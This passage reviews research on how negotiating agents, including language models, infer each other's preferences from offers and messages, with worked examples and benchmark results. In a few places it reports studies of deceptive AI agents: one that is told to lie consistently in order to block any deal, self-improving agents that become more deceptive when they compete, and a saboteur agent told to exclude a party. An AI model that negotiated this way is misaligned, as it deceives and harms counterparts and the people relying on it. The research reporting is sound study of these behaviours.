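One way to detect a lie is to compare a player's words with its offers. If South says it hardly needs staff but asks for all of them in every offer, North has reason to doubt the statement. Gratch and colleagues say such discrepancies can be a good sign of deception. But a careful liar keeps its words and offers consistent. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiations between several language models, gives an adversary false public priorities and instructs it to keep its words and votes consistent with them. The adversary's real aim is to prevent any agreement. A consistency check would find nothing wrong with an adversary that followed these instructions.

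North can instead test South's claims about what it wants. Gratch and colleagues suggest making a counteroffer that would be just as good for South if South were telling the truth. The man with the fruit could propose taking the apples and leaving the woman the oranges. If she likes all fruit equally, as she says, she has no reason to object.

In the labs' case, North could offer South all the space and half of the machines. Under the weights North thinks most likely, that is worth 0.75 to South, more than the 0.7 South would get from its own third offer. The offer is actually worth only 0.35 to South, so South would have to refuse and explain why. But if those weights were correct, South would accept, and North would get 0.4 instead of the 0.6 that South had already offered.

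North could also give more weight to offers that would have been risky for South to fake. Faking an offer is risky if the other side might accept it, so North should learn little from an offer that South expected it to refuse. Suppose North ignored the false offer and treated the third offer as South's first concession, with a target of 0.9. North would then assign the true weights a probability of 0.44 and estimate that the deal was worth 0.88 to South, just as it did after two honest offers. This defence requires North to know what South expected. If South knew nothing about North's preferences, offering to give up the staff would have been risky and therefore better evidence.

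A player's past conduct is also hard to fake. Gratch and colleagues point out that a company that told different lies to different customers could be caught if the customers compared what they had been told. Past honesty is a weaker guide to agents that keep learning. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that self-improving language-model agents became more deceptive when they competed, because deceptive strategies transferred to new tasks better than honest ones.

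Finally, North could assume less about South's strategy, but a weaker assumption can still be wrong. If North assumes only that South never proposes a deal worth less than its fallback, the original false offer breaks that rule, and North would rule out South's true weights. If South used the safer version and gave up only half of the staff, North would still consider the true weights possible, but three other hypotheses would remain equally likely.

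The method that treats an offer's probability as proportional to its utility is harder to mislead. After the false offer and the one that follows it, the probability of the true weights falls only from 0.17 to 0.14. But this method also learns slowly from honest offers.

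## What language adds to offers as evidence

After South's three honest offers, North gave the true weights a probability of 0.71. South could instead have said, "Staff matter most to us, then office space, then machines." Only one of North's six hypotheses has that ranking, so North wouldn't need the offers if it knew the statement was true.

Language can also convey information that an offer can't. South might explain that it needs staff for a project that ends in the spring, which would help North think of deals that neither lab has proposed. South might also say that the value of one issue depends on another, which additive weights leave out. North can also ask whether South would rather have half the machines or half the space. The answer compares two outcomes directly without either lab having to propose them.

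Wording can suggest how strongly someone feels. *MIND* (2026), a system in which agents negotiate travel plans, prompts a language model to guess the other side's priority on a scale from 1 to 10. Words like "must" and "essential" suggest 9 or 10, while "prefer" and "nice to have" suggest 1 to 4. The prompt then recommends yielding if the other side seems to care more. A counterpart that knew this rule could try to win concessions by writing "must" about everything.

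### When a costless statement is believable

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty and commit nobody to anything. An offer is different because the other side may accept it, which made South's false offer of all the staff risky. If South had just said it didn't need staff, North would have had nothing to accept.

Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. Suppose again that North has no fallback and time for only one offer, and that it believes whatever South tells it.

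| What South says | Is it true? | What North asks for | South's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Half of everything | 0.5 |
| "Machines matter least to us" | Yes | Machines and half the space | 0.75 |
| "Space matters least to us" | No | Half the machines and all the space | 0.65 |
| "Staff matter least to us" | No | Half of everything | 0.5 |
| "Staff first, then space, then machines" | Yes | Machines and space | 0.6 |
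| "Space first, then staff, then machines" | No | Machines and half the space | 0.75 |

If South names only the resource it values least, it does best by telling the truth. With any of the other five sets of weights, it would also gain nothing by naming the wrong one. North can therefore trust this statement even though South gives up nothing to make it. A complete ranking is less trustworthy. South would get 0.6 by giving its true ranking and 0.75 by swapping staff and space, so North has good reason to doubt how South ranks those two.

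North can allow for such doubts with Bayes' rule. Suppose South says that staff matter most to it. If North thinks South would name its real first priority 80% of the time and each of the other two resources 10% of the time, the statement raises the probability that staff come first from one third to 0.8. If North thinks South would name staff whatever its weights were, the statement leaves the probability at one third, as South's opening demand for everything did. North can include offers in the same update, but it then needs models of both South's honesty and South's bidding.

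### Predicting priorities from a dialogue

Two collections of negotiations gave researchers material for studying this kind of evidence. Lewis and colleagues introduced one of them, Deal or No Deal, in 2017. Its players divide books, hats and balls. The researchers trained neural networks to negotiate in natural language from start to finish, and any estimate of the other side's values stayed implicit in the networks.

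Chawla and colleagues followed in 2021 with CaSiNo, which contains 1,030 dialogues between people dividing supplies for a camping trip. There are three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each person privately ranks the three goods and gets 5 points for each package of their first choice, 4 for their second and 3 for their third. A partner therefore has one of six priority orders, just as South has one of six sets of weights.

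In 2022, Chawla and colleagues introduced the task of predicting a partner's order of priorities from part of a dialogue. Their best model, based on the language model RoBERTa, predicted the whole order with 49% accuracy and the first priority with 70%, compared with 17% and 33% for guessing. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, reached 54% and 76% by training a model with 8 billion parameters on the task. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 37% and 63%, worse than RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters but was trained for the task.

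### Correct guesses and calibrated beliefs

A negotiator needs to know how much to rely on a guess, so Cui and Lin built a system that gives a probability to each of the six orders at every turn. They started with a "teacher", an adapted version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The teacher works in three steps:

1. It reads the dialogue so far and scores how well the dialogue fits each possible order.
2. It turns these scores into a posterior over the six orders.
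3. It lists every way of dividing the goods and adds its own points for each division to the points it expects the partner to get. It uses these totals to decide whether to accept an offer or make another.

They then trained a "student", based on the same 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate the teacher. The student writes out its six probabilities along with its next move and message, so researchers can check its stated beliefs at every turn.

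Cui and Lin judge the probabilities by their Brier score:

Brier = (1/6) Σ (p(θ) − y(θ))²

Here p(θ) is the probability the forecast gives to order θ, and y(θ) is 1 for the true order and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gives all six orders the same probability scores 0.139, and one that is certain of a wrong order scores 0.333. North's probabilities would score 0.02 after South's three honest offers and 0.32 after the false concession and the offer that followed it.

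The next table gives results for 1,054 turns from 150 dialogues that Cui and Lin kept out of training.

| Source of the probabilities | Most probable order is correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Not reported | 0.085 |
| Student | 52% | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules | 19% | 0.134 |
| Equal probabilities | 17% | 0.139 |
| Model trained directly on the true orders | 45% | 0.163 |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | Not reported | 0.194 |

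The model trained on the true orders picked the right one 45% of the time, far more often than chance, but its probabilities were worse than equal ones because it was overconfident. A model with that accuracy would score about 0.12 if it gave the order it ranked first a probability of 45% and divided the rest evenly. If it were always certain, it would score about 0.18, which is worse. A model that is always certain has to be right more than 58% of the time to do better than equal probabilities.

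The comparison with Llama-3.3-70B is less fair than it looks because Cui and Lin asked that model for its answer five times and used the vote shares as probabilities. Five matching answers therefore counted as complete certainty, which may exaggerate the model's confidence. The student was also overconfident. Its average confidence was 73%, but the order it rated most likely was correct only 52% of the time.

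The teacher did much better than the keyword rules, which suggests that it picked up indirect remarks as well as plain statements of preference. But it needed the whole conversation. When Cui and Lin had the model score only the partner's latest message and combined the scores by Bayes' rule, the best result was 0.176, and the probabilities got worse as the evidence accumulated. A remark such as "that works for me" means little without the proposal it answers. The teacher's hypotheses and posterior are Bayesian in form, but the language model itself combines most of the evidence from different turns.

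The method also worked to some extent on Deal or No Deal, which the teacher had not been trained on. For that test, Cui and Lin used a slightly different scale, on which equal probabilities score 0.167. The teacher's method scored 0.134 after they renamed the goods to match CaSiNo's, and 0.117 with a few examples from the new game. They included only cases where the partner ranked all three goods without ties.

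An agent's stated posterior may also have little effect on its moves. To test this, Cui and Lin replaced the student's probabilities with complete certainty about one order before it chose its move. This changed the move on 1.5% of turns when the order was correct and 1.8% when it was wrong. The student had learned to report beliefs and to choose moves, but its moves hardly depended on the beliefs it reported.

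### The message and the preferences behind it

Researchers using CaSiNo know each person's priorities, but they can't rerun a conversation with something changed. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models as negotiators instead, then varied the conditions under which a model read the finished transcripts. They don't name the two model families they used, so it's hard to tell how current the results are.

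They created 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts. Each had five issues with five possible outcomes:

- Two issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the players could gain by trading them.
- One mattered equally to both, and they wanted opposite outcomes.
- One was compatible, meaning that both wanted the same outcome.
- One mattered little to either side.

The agents negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. They swapped roles and were either told to be honest about their priorities or allowed to mislead.

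The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. But their deals lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and only 0.7% were on the Pareto frontier. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to choose the outcome both wanted on the compatible issue. People make a similar mistake when they assume their interests conflict with the other side's.

A deal chosen at random from those acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1% of the joint value and missed the shared interest 75.2% of the time. So the conversation helped the agents create slightly more value but did not help them notice their shared interest. Deception was not the main cause of the lost value, since agents told to be honest still lost 19.5%.

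To find out what a reader could learn from these conversations, Li and colleagues gave the transcripts to a single model and asked it about each negotiator's partner. They did this for both sides of all 160 negotiations under nine conditions, for a total of 2,880 probes. Across conditions, they kept the transcript's evidence about the partner the same and changed one other factor.

Reading as one of the negotiators, the model named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five issues. It recognised the compatible issue only 36.9% of the time, and its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents with no list of their partner's preferences also inferred them from conversation better than chance, though even informed agents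 often failed to benefit from what they knew.

Li and colleagues then changed the reader's own interests. If an outsider reading the record of the labs' negotiation cares most about staff and assumes that South does too, they will be right without having learned anything from the record, while an outsider who cares most about machines will be wrong if they make the same kind of assumption. The model showed this kind of projection. It identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its payoffs matched the partner's, but only 51.6% of the time when they were opposed. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers in both cases.

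As an outside reader without this change to its payoffs, the model was right 53.8% of the time. Most of the 15-point difference therefore came from extra correct answers when its payoffs matched the partner's, rather than extra mistakes when they were opposed. Real negotiators seldom have payoffs that match their partner's. In these scenarios, the two sides never had the same top priority, so a negotiator that assumed its partner shared its own was always wrong. Li and colleagues recommend that tests report accuracy separately for players with similar and opposed preferences, because a test with similar players makes a model look more perceptive than it is.

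Other changes made less difference. With identical offers, accuracy was 52.5% when the partner's messages were rewritten in an assertive tone and 47.2% when they were rewritten in an accommodating tone. Describing the partner as senior instead of junior had no effect on accuracy but raised the estimate of the partner's reservation value by 1.1 points.

The model's confidence would have been little help to a negotiator deciding which of its answers to trust. Across these conditions, its average confidence of about 53% was close to its accuracy of about 54%. But its confidence was nearly the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 53.7% when it was right and 52.0% when it was wrong.

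In the last probe, the model had to predict what the partner believed about the negotiator. It predicted the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the same model supplied both the prediction and the partner's belief. Two readings of one transcript by one model would often agree even if neither involved any thought about the partner. The projection test avoids this problem because it compares the model's answers with the partner's true payoffs.

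### Separating belief from action

A poor deal may result from a wrong belief about the counterpart or from a bad decision based on a correct one. TERMS-Bench, the test of price bargaining introduced earlier, distinguishes these causes. Zhang and colleagues wrote fixed rules for the counterpart's prices, acceptances and exits, so they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe and how well a near-ideal player would do. They also ask each agent to report its beliefs about the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance.

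Each of the 13 language models tested took part in 1,800 negotiations. Belief error is the average error across the three hidden attributes. The last column gives the agent's average share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices, counting only negotiations where a deal was possible.

| Model | Belief error | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 0.60 |
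| GLM-5.1 | 0.218 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.228 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.228 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.229 | 0.66 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.236 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.237 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 0.53 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.247 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0.260 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 0.64 |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but earned less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the least accurate. The models may still have used their beliefs. The accuracy score is an average that gives stance as much weight as the reservation price, and stance was the largest source of error, so a model could score poorly while knowing roughly the worst price the other player would accept. More surprisingly, the stronger models' beliefs did not improve over ten rounds, and some got worse.

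Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues first gave agents the ideal observer's posterior, then told them the counterpart's actual type. The correct posterior closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the near-ideal player, and 18% for Grok 4.20. The near-ideal player uses the same posterior, so these models fell short mostly because they were less skilled at bargaining under uncertainty. When told the counterpart's type, Grok 4.20 closed the gap almost completely, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the near-ideal player, which doesn't know the type.

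In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini the counterpart's type. Both models then reported nearly perfect beliefs, but GPT-5's share of the possible gain rose from 0.56 to 0.97, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.20 to 0.18.

TERMS-Bench also tests what the counterpart's messages contribute. The simulator first fixes the counterpart's price, then GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with it. The message's tone reflects the counterpart's stance in some cases and is always neutral for other counterparts with the same bargaining rules. All 13 models earned less when the tone was informative, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the possible gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction, with models conceding too much to friendly counterparts and responding badly to pressure.

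Three of the models also negotiated without messages, and the average share of the possible gain rose for each, from 0.67 to 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.59 to 0.63 for Grok 4.20 and from 0.19 to 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini. Only the increase for Grok 4.20 was clearly larger than chance variation. The three models' belief errors changed by less than 0.011, so they had learned almost nothing about the counterpart from the messages.

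Words can still be useful evidence. These messages could reveal a counterpart's stance through their tone, but they hinted only indirectly at its reservation price, because the simulator set the tone partly according to how much of the remaining distance to that price the counterpart had just conceded. There were also no priorities to compare, since price was the only issue. In CaSiNo, people talk about which goods they need, and Cui and Lin's teacher learned a good deal from what they said.

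The effect of better beliefs may also depend on what the beliefs are about. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026) trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to infer its counterpart's preferences and predict its next action. Versions that predicted actions more accurately tended to negotiate better, but accuracy about preferences had little relationship with how well they negotiated. The most recent large models named in any of these studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not hold for models released since.

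## Estimating several parties at once

Suppose a third laboratory, West, joins the negotiation. Each resource now goes entirely to one lab, and all three labs must sign for a deal to go through. North has to estimate what South wants and what West wants, usually with less evidence about each.

The simplest approach is to keep a separate opponent model for each counterpart. With six hypotheses about South and six about West, North tracks 12 probabilities. Tracking every combination would take 36. With five counterparts, separate models would take 30 probabilities and tracking every combination would take 7,776. But separate models ignore connections between counterparts. If South knows West well, for example, South's offers are also evidence about West.

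Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, describe an agent that estimates how likely each counterpart is to accept a given deal and uses that probability as a stand-in for the deal's utility to that counterpart. They note that such an agent usually can't tell whether a counterpart cares only about its own utility or also about the group's.

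### Offers with more than one audience

Suppose South proposes that North get the machines, West the space and South the staff. If South were bargaining with North alone, giving up the space would suggest that South cares less about space than about staff. With West also bargaining, South may value the space highly but give it up because it thinks West would refuse any deal without it. To interpret the offer, North needs to know what South believes about West.

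The pace of concessions is also harder to interpret. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* gives the example of two agents that each match whichever counterpart concedes most, while a third hardly concedes. The first two keep conceding in response to each other and may end up with a deal that mainly benefits the third. If North fitted a concession curve to one of the first two, the curve would partly reflect the other's behaviour.

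Having more players provides one new kind of evidence, because an acceptance no longer has to end the negotiation. Under the stacked protocol, West can accept North's proposal and South can still refuse it. North then knows the deal is good enough for West and can use this in its next offer.

However, refusals can hide evidence. If South rejects North's proposal and makes its own, West responds to South's proposal, and North doesn't find out whether West would have accepted the original. Each player also gets fewer moves when more players share the available turns. In 24 turns, two players make 12 moves each, but six players make only four each.

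### How errors add up

Suppose North makes a proposal to five counterparts, and each will accept it with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five accept is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise that chance to 90%, North would need a proposal that each counterpart accepts with probability of about 0.98.

The parties' decisions are rarely independent. If each of five counterparts has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all five accept depends on how their interests are related. If they all want the same things, they accept or refuse together, and the chance of agreement is 90%. If their interests conflict so much that no two of them ever refuse the same proposal, the chance falls to 50%, because the five 10% risks of refusal add up.

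North's own errors can also be linked. If it assumes that everyone concedes slowly, it may misread all five counterparts in the same way. The projection that Li and colleagues found could also skew several estimates at once, since a model that projects its priorities onto one counterpart may well do so to all of them. Li and colleagues did not test this because their negotiations had only two players.

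Linked errors matter most when a deal can go ahead despite one refusal. If five counterparts each accept independently with probability 0.9, allowing one refusal raises the chance of success from 59% to 92%. If they always accept or refuse together, the chance stays at 90%, because whenever one refuses, all five do.

### A six-party game

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a classroom exercise into a widely used test for language models. A company called SportCo wants to build a sports facility. It negotiates with the Department of Tourism, which would help fund the project, and with an environmental league, a labour union, the host city's mayor and a group of other cities. They have to settle five issues:

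- where to build
- how much ecological damage to allow
- how many jobs to reserve for union members
- how much federal money to provide
- how much compensation to pay the other cities

There are 720 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of discussion, SportCo makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties. These must include SportCo and the Department of Tourism, which both have a veto.

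A veto makes some estimates more important than others. The next table shows SportCo's chance of success, assuming its proposal meets its own minimum and the other parties respond independently.

| Probability that each party accepts | All six must agree | Five are enough, including both veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 for the Department of Tourism, 0.9 for the rest | 0.46 | 0.66 |
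| 0.7 for one party without a veto, 0.9 for the rest | 0.46 | 0.81 |

When everyone must agree, it makes no difference which party SportCo is less sure of, but when agreement from five is enough, doubt about the other veto holder hurts SportCo much more than doubt about anyone else.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran the game with fewer players. GPT-4 agents reached unanimous agreement 90% of the time with three players, 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six. The need for more players to accept would not by itself produce such a steep fall. If two counterparts both accept 90% of the time and decide independently, each accepts about 95% of the time, so five would all accept 77% of the time, not 33%. Adding parties also reduces the number of deals that suit everyone.

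Newer models have done better than GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The models satisfied at least five parties in 90–95% of games and all six in 55–65%.

It's less clear whether telling a model to think about the other parties' preferences helps. In the original study, removing that instruction cut GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 60%. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues made the same change, GPT-4o mini stayed at 55% and Qwen2.5-72B at 90%.

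### Coalitions and expected votes

If a deal needs the support of only five of six parties, those five can agree at the expense of the sixth. Abdelnabi and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the negotiation by isolating a particular party. The attack worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the veto holders, and the target got a lower score in the final deal. A player's argument for a deal may therefore reflect whom it wants to exclude as well as what it wants for itself.

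Voters also have to predict each other. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, a deal needs four of five votes, and one party secretly wants no deal at all. The four honest parties could always have passed a deal without the obstructor. But some of them correctly expected the obstructor to reject a proposal, wrongly took this as proof that the proposal would fail, and voted on that basis.

### Turning remarks into probabilities

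*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder version of the six-party game to test a method that learns from both offers and words. In this version, only 21 of the 720 deals satisfy at least five parties including both veto holders, and three satisfy all six. Individually, the parties would accept between 147 deals (the Department of Tourism) and 480 (the environmental league). If their preferences were unrelated, about ten deals would suit everyone. There are only three because the parties' interests conflict. For example, higher compensation helps the other cities but costs SportCo money.

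The method starts with Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian model. For each counterpart, it pairs 120 rankings of the five issues with 720 combinations of value functions, which gives 86,400 hypotheses. It scores offers against a falling target, as before, then adds evidence from language in three steps.

1. A language model turns each remark into one or more signals. A signal has a target, which is an issue, an option or a comparison between two of either, and a stance, which is "prefer" or "oppose".
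2. Luce's choice rule gives the probability of the signal under each hypothesis. The rule says that people choose an item with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Under hypothesis h, the probability that a player expresses a preference for issue x is

P(prefer x | h) = wₓ / Σ w

3. The method multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

P(h | offer, signal) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(signal | h) × P(h)

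In the two-lab example, South's second honest offer left two hypotheses with a probability of 0.44 each, one that South values staff most and one that it values space most. Suppose South then says that staff are important to it, a remark with a probability of 0.6 under the true weights and 0.3 under the rival hypothesis. After this update, the true weights have a probability of 0.60 and the rival 0.30.

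The multiplication is valid only if offers and signals are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. That is doubtful here, because the language model is also told to look for preferences in the proposed deals. The same offer can therefore count twice, which would make the estimate too confident.

Konishi and colleagues also assume that speakers are broadly truthful. Under Luce's rule, a false statement that staff are important would change North's probabilities as much as a true one. They suggest adding a reliability score that falls when a player's words don't match its offers.

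### More agreement without more accuracy

Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations for each method, with GPT-4.1 playing every party. They compared the combined method with one that used only offers and one that had the language model guess the other parties' scores directly. In some runs only SportCo estimated preferences, and in others all six parties did.

| Method | All six satisfied, only SportCo estimates | All six satisfied, everyone estimates | At least five satisfied, only SportCo estimates | At least five satisfied, everyone estimates |
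|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and words | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Offers alone | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Direct guess | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

With no explicit estimation, the agents satisfied all six parties in 0.37 of negotiations and at least five in 0.76.

The combined method produced the most unanimous deals, but offers alone produced the most deals that satisfied at least five parties. Adding words to the offers therefore left one party out less often but failed completely slightly more often. Neither difference is large. With 500 runs, the gap between 0.62 and 0.56 is about twice its standard error. The gap between either figure and the direct guess is far too large to be chance.

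The accuracy figures don't follow the same order. Konishi and colleagues measured the mean squared error of SportCo's estimates, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true scores.

| Method | Mayor | Other cities | Union | Department of Tourism | Environmental league | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers and words | 159 | 217 | 120 | 99 | 201 | 159 |
| Offers alone | 112 | 232 | 155 | 120 | 324 | 189 |
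| Direct guess | 167 | 238 | 185 | 96 | 129 | 163 |

On average, the direct guess was more accurate than using offers alone and almost as accurate as the combined method. But when everyone used the direct guess, it led to fewer unanimous deals than making no explicit estimate.

Part of the explanation is that these errors are only for SportCo's estimates. When only SportCo made estimates, the direct guess reached 0.40, not much worse than the 0.45 for offers alone. The gap was large when the other five parties also guessed, and Konishi and colleagues do not report how accurate those guesses were.

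The average also depends heavily on the environmental league. The direct guess has a lower error than offers alone when the league is included, but a higher one without it, at about 172 against 155. A language model can easily guess what an environmental league wants, but the league is also the easiest party to satisfy. The other cities matter more for unanimity, since 14 of the 18 deals that satisfy exactly five parties fail to satisfy them. All three methods estimated their scores poorly.

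Mean squared error also treats every option alike, but agreement depends on whether a party's total reaches its minimum. An error of 159 means SportCo typically misjudged an option by about 13 points. One of the three unanimous deals exceeds the minimum by 1 point for SportCo, 2 each for the Department of Tourism and the environmental league, and 4 for the other cities. The combined method doesn't estimate these minimums, so SportCo would not know which deals the others would accept even if it estimated every score perfectly.

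The agents may also have learned some preferences from the description of the game rather than from anyone's behaviour. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), SportCo wrote a final proposal in the original game without exchanging any messages. GPT-4o mini satisfied at least five parties 90% of the time, compared with 80% after a full negotiation. The parties' names and the public description of the issues had already revealed much of what the parties wanted. Konishi and colleagues also gave their language model the rules of the game and told it to infer unstated preferences.

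SportCo could even do well in their version by choosing a middle option on every issue. Three issues have one middle option and the other two have two each, which makes four compromise deals. One falls below SportCo's own minimum, so SportCo can reject it. Of the remaining three, two satisfy all six parties and the third satisfies five. Choosing among them at random would satisfy all six parties 67% of the time and at least five every time. That beats every method in the experiment without estimating the other parties' payoffs.

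## How errors in the estimate change the deal

SportCo could ignore the other parties' payoffs because the compromise deals happened to suit nearly everyone. In the labs' negotiation, the obvious compromise of splitting everything in half is the wasteful deal, so North's beliefs about South's payoffs matter more.

Suppose time has almost run out and North can make one final offer. North has no fallback and knows that South's is worth 0.5. North offers the deal that is best for itself among those it thinks South values at 0.5 or more. South's true weights are still 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

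| What North believes (machines, space, staff) | What North offers South | Value to South, by North's estimate | True value to South | What North gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (the truth) | Staff | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | Staff | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Staff and half the space | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Staff and half the machines | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
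| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (North's own weights) | Half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | Space | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0, because South refuses |

Confusing South's weights on machines and space does no harm, because North keeps both resources anyway. Confusing South's weights on space and staff makes North give away half of the space. That deal is still on the Pareto frontier, so the error helps South and hurts North without wasting anything.

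If North thinks South cares most about machines, it gives South half of North's own favourite resource, which South hardly wants. North gets 0.6 and South 0.65, although another deal would have given each of them 0.75. The result is even worse if North assumes that South has the same preferences as North. North then sees no possible trade and halves everything, which leaves South no better off than it would be without a deal.

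In the last row, North offers only the space and South refuses. How much North loses from an error therefore depends on the error's direction. If North underestimates what a deal is worth to South, it gives away more than it needs to. If it overestimates and the deal turns out to be worth 0.49, it gets nothing.

Errors about South's reservation value have a narrower range of effects than errors about its weights. If North knows the weights but overestimates the reservation value, it may give away too much, and if it underestimates the value, South may refuse. North still knows which deals are on the frontier, so it never proposes a wasteful one.

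### Using all of the posterior

After South's three honest offers, North gave the true weights a probability of 0.71. It gave 0.23 to the hypothesis that space matters most and machines least, and 0.06 to the hypothesis that staff matter most and space least. An agent that kept only its best guess would offer South the staff alone.

| Final offer to South | Probability that South accepts | North's utility if South accepts | Expected utility |
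|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Staff and half the space | Almost 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The safer offer is better by about 0.06, although both calculations use the same evidence. An agent that used only South's average weights would also offer just the staff, since the staff is worth 0.53 to South under those weights. The riskier offer would have succeeded, but North couldn't have known that. North should take the risk only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 0.75/0.9, or about 83%.

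Under the same probabilities, if North could learn South's weights before making its offer, it would expect to get 0.9 in 77% of cases and 0.75 in the other 23%, an average of 0.87. Learning the weights would therefore be worth about 0.12 to North, twice as much as it gains by taking its uncertainty into account.

Recent agents differ in how much of their uncertainty they use. The one in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) assigns probabilities to a range of possible discount factors for its counterpart. After each proposal, it updates these probabilities by comparing the share the counterpart asked for with the share each discount factor predicts, and it limits how far any single offer can move them. It then chooses its next offer using only the average discount factor, weighted by those probabilities. This loses little when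 the best offer changes gradually with the discount factor, but an average can hide a serious risk of refusal, as it does in North's case.

*ASTRA* (2025) comes closer to North's calculation. It uses linear programming to generate several candidate offers, then scores each one for its probability of acceptance and its strategic merit. It ranks offers by a weighted sum of the two scores, whereas expected utility multiplies the probability by the payoff. The sum can favour an offer that the other side will almost certainly refuse, if the offer's strategic score is high enough.

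### A margin for error

An agent may have a single estimate and no probabilities, but some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. Let U(x) be the true value of deal x to South, Û(x) North's estimate of it, and r South's reservation value. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e:

|Û(x) − U(x)| ≤ e for every deal x

North can then protect itself by offering only deals for which Û(x) is at least r + e.

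1. South gains from accepting any such deal, or at least loses nothing, because U(x) ≥ Û(x) − e ≥ r.
2. The rule never excludes a deal that is really worth r + 2e or more to South, because North's estimate for that deal is at least r + e.
3. North therefore does at least as well as it would if it knew South's payoffs exactly and South's limit were r + 2e.

After the three honest offers, North's average weights are about 0.11, 0.36 and 0.53. Their largest error on any of the 27 deals is 0.07, so North should offer only deals that it estimates are worth at least 0.57 to South. An offer of the staff alone no longer qualifies, so North adds half of the space and gets 0.75, the same as if South's limit were 0.64 and North knew South's weights.

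The margin lowers North's payoff by 0.15 here, but it would not have lowered it at all if North's estimate had been slightly better. The staff are actually worth 0.6 to South, which is 0.5 + 2 × 0.05, so the rule would never exclude that deal if North's errors were at most 0.05. Because there are only 27 deals, North's loss rises in steps as the error grows.

If North's estimate of the reservation value could also be wrong, by up to d, the margin becomes e + d and the bound becomes r + 2(e + d). Following the rule can then make North give up a lot. Suppose North knew South's weights but estimated South's reservation value at 0.73 when it was 0.5, an error about as large as the average that Li and colleagues found, and added a margin of 0.23. North would then offer only deals worth at least 0.96 to South, and the only such deal gives South everything.

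A margin's usefulness also depends on the number chosen for e, and an agent's own confidence is a poor guide to that number. After South's false concession, North assigned a probability of 0.95 to weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which misjudge the value of the staff by 0.5. North would have needed a margin of 0.5 to be safe, but it had good reason to think a small one would be enough.

### What a model added in 17,920 matches

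Competitions compare whole agents, so a good result may have nothing to do with the opponent model. In *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012), Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues took the models out of competition agents and put each one into the same negotiators. They ran 17,920 matches across seven scenarios and eight counterparts. Each negotiator had a target for its own utility that fell over time. It used the model only to choose among deals close to that target, proposing the one that seemed best for the counterpart.

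The table shows some of the results when each match had a limit of three minutes.

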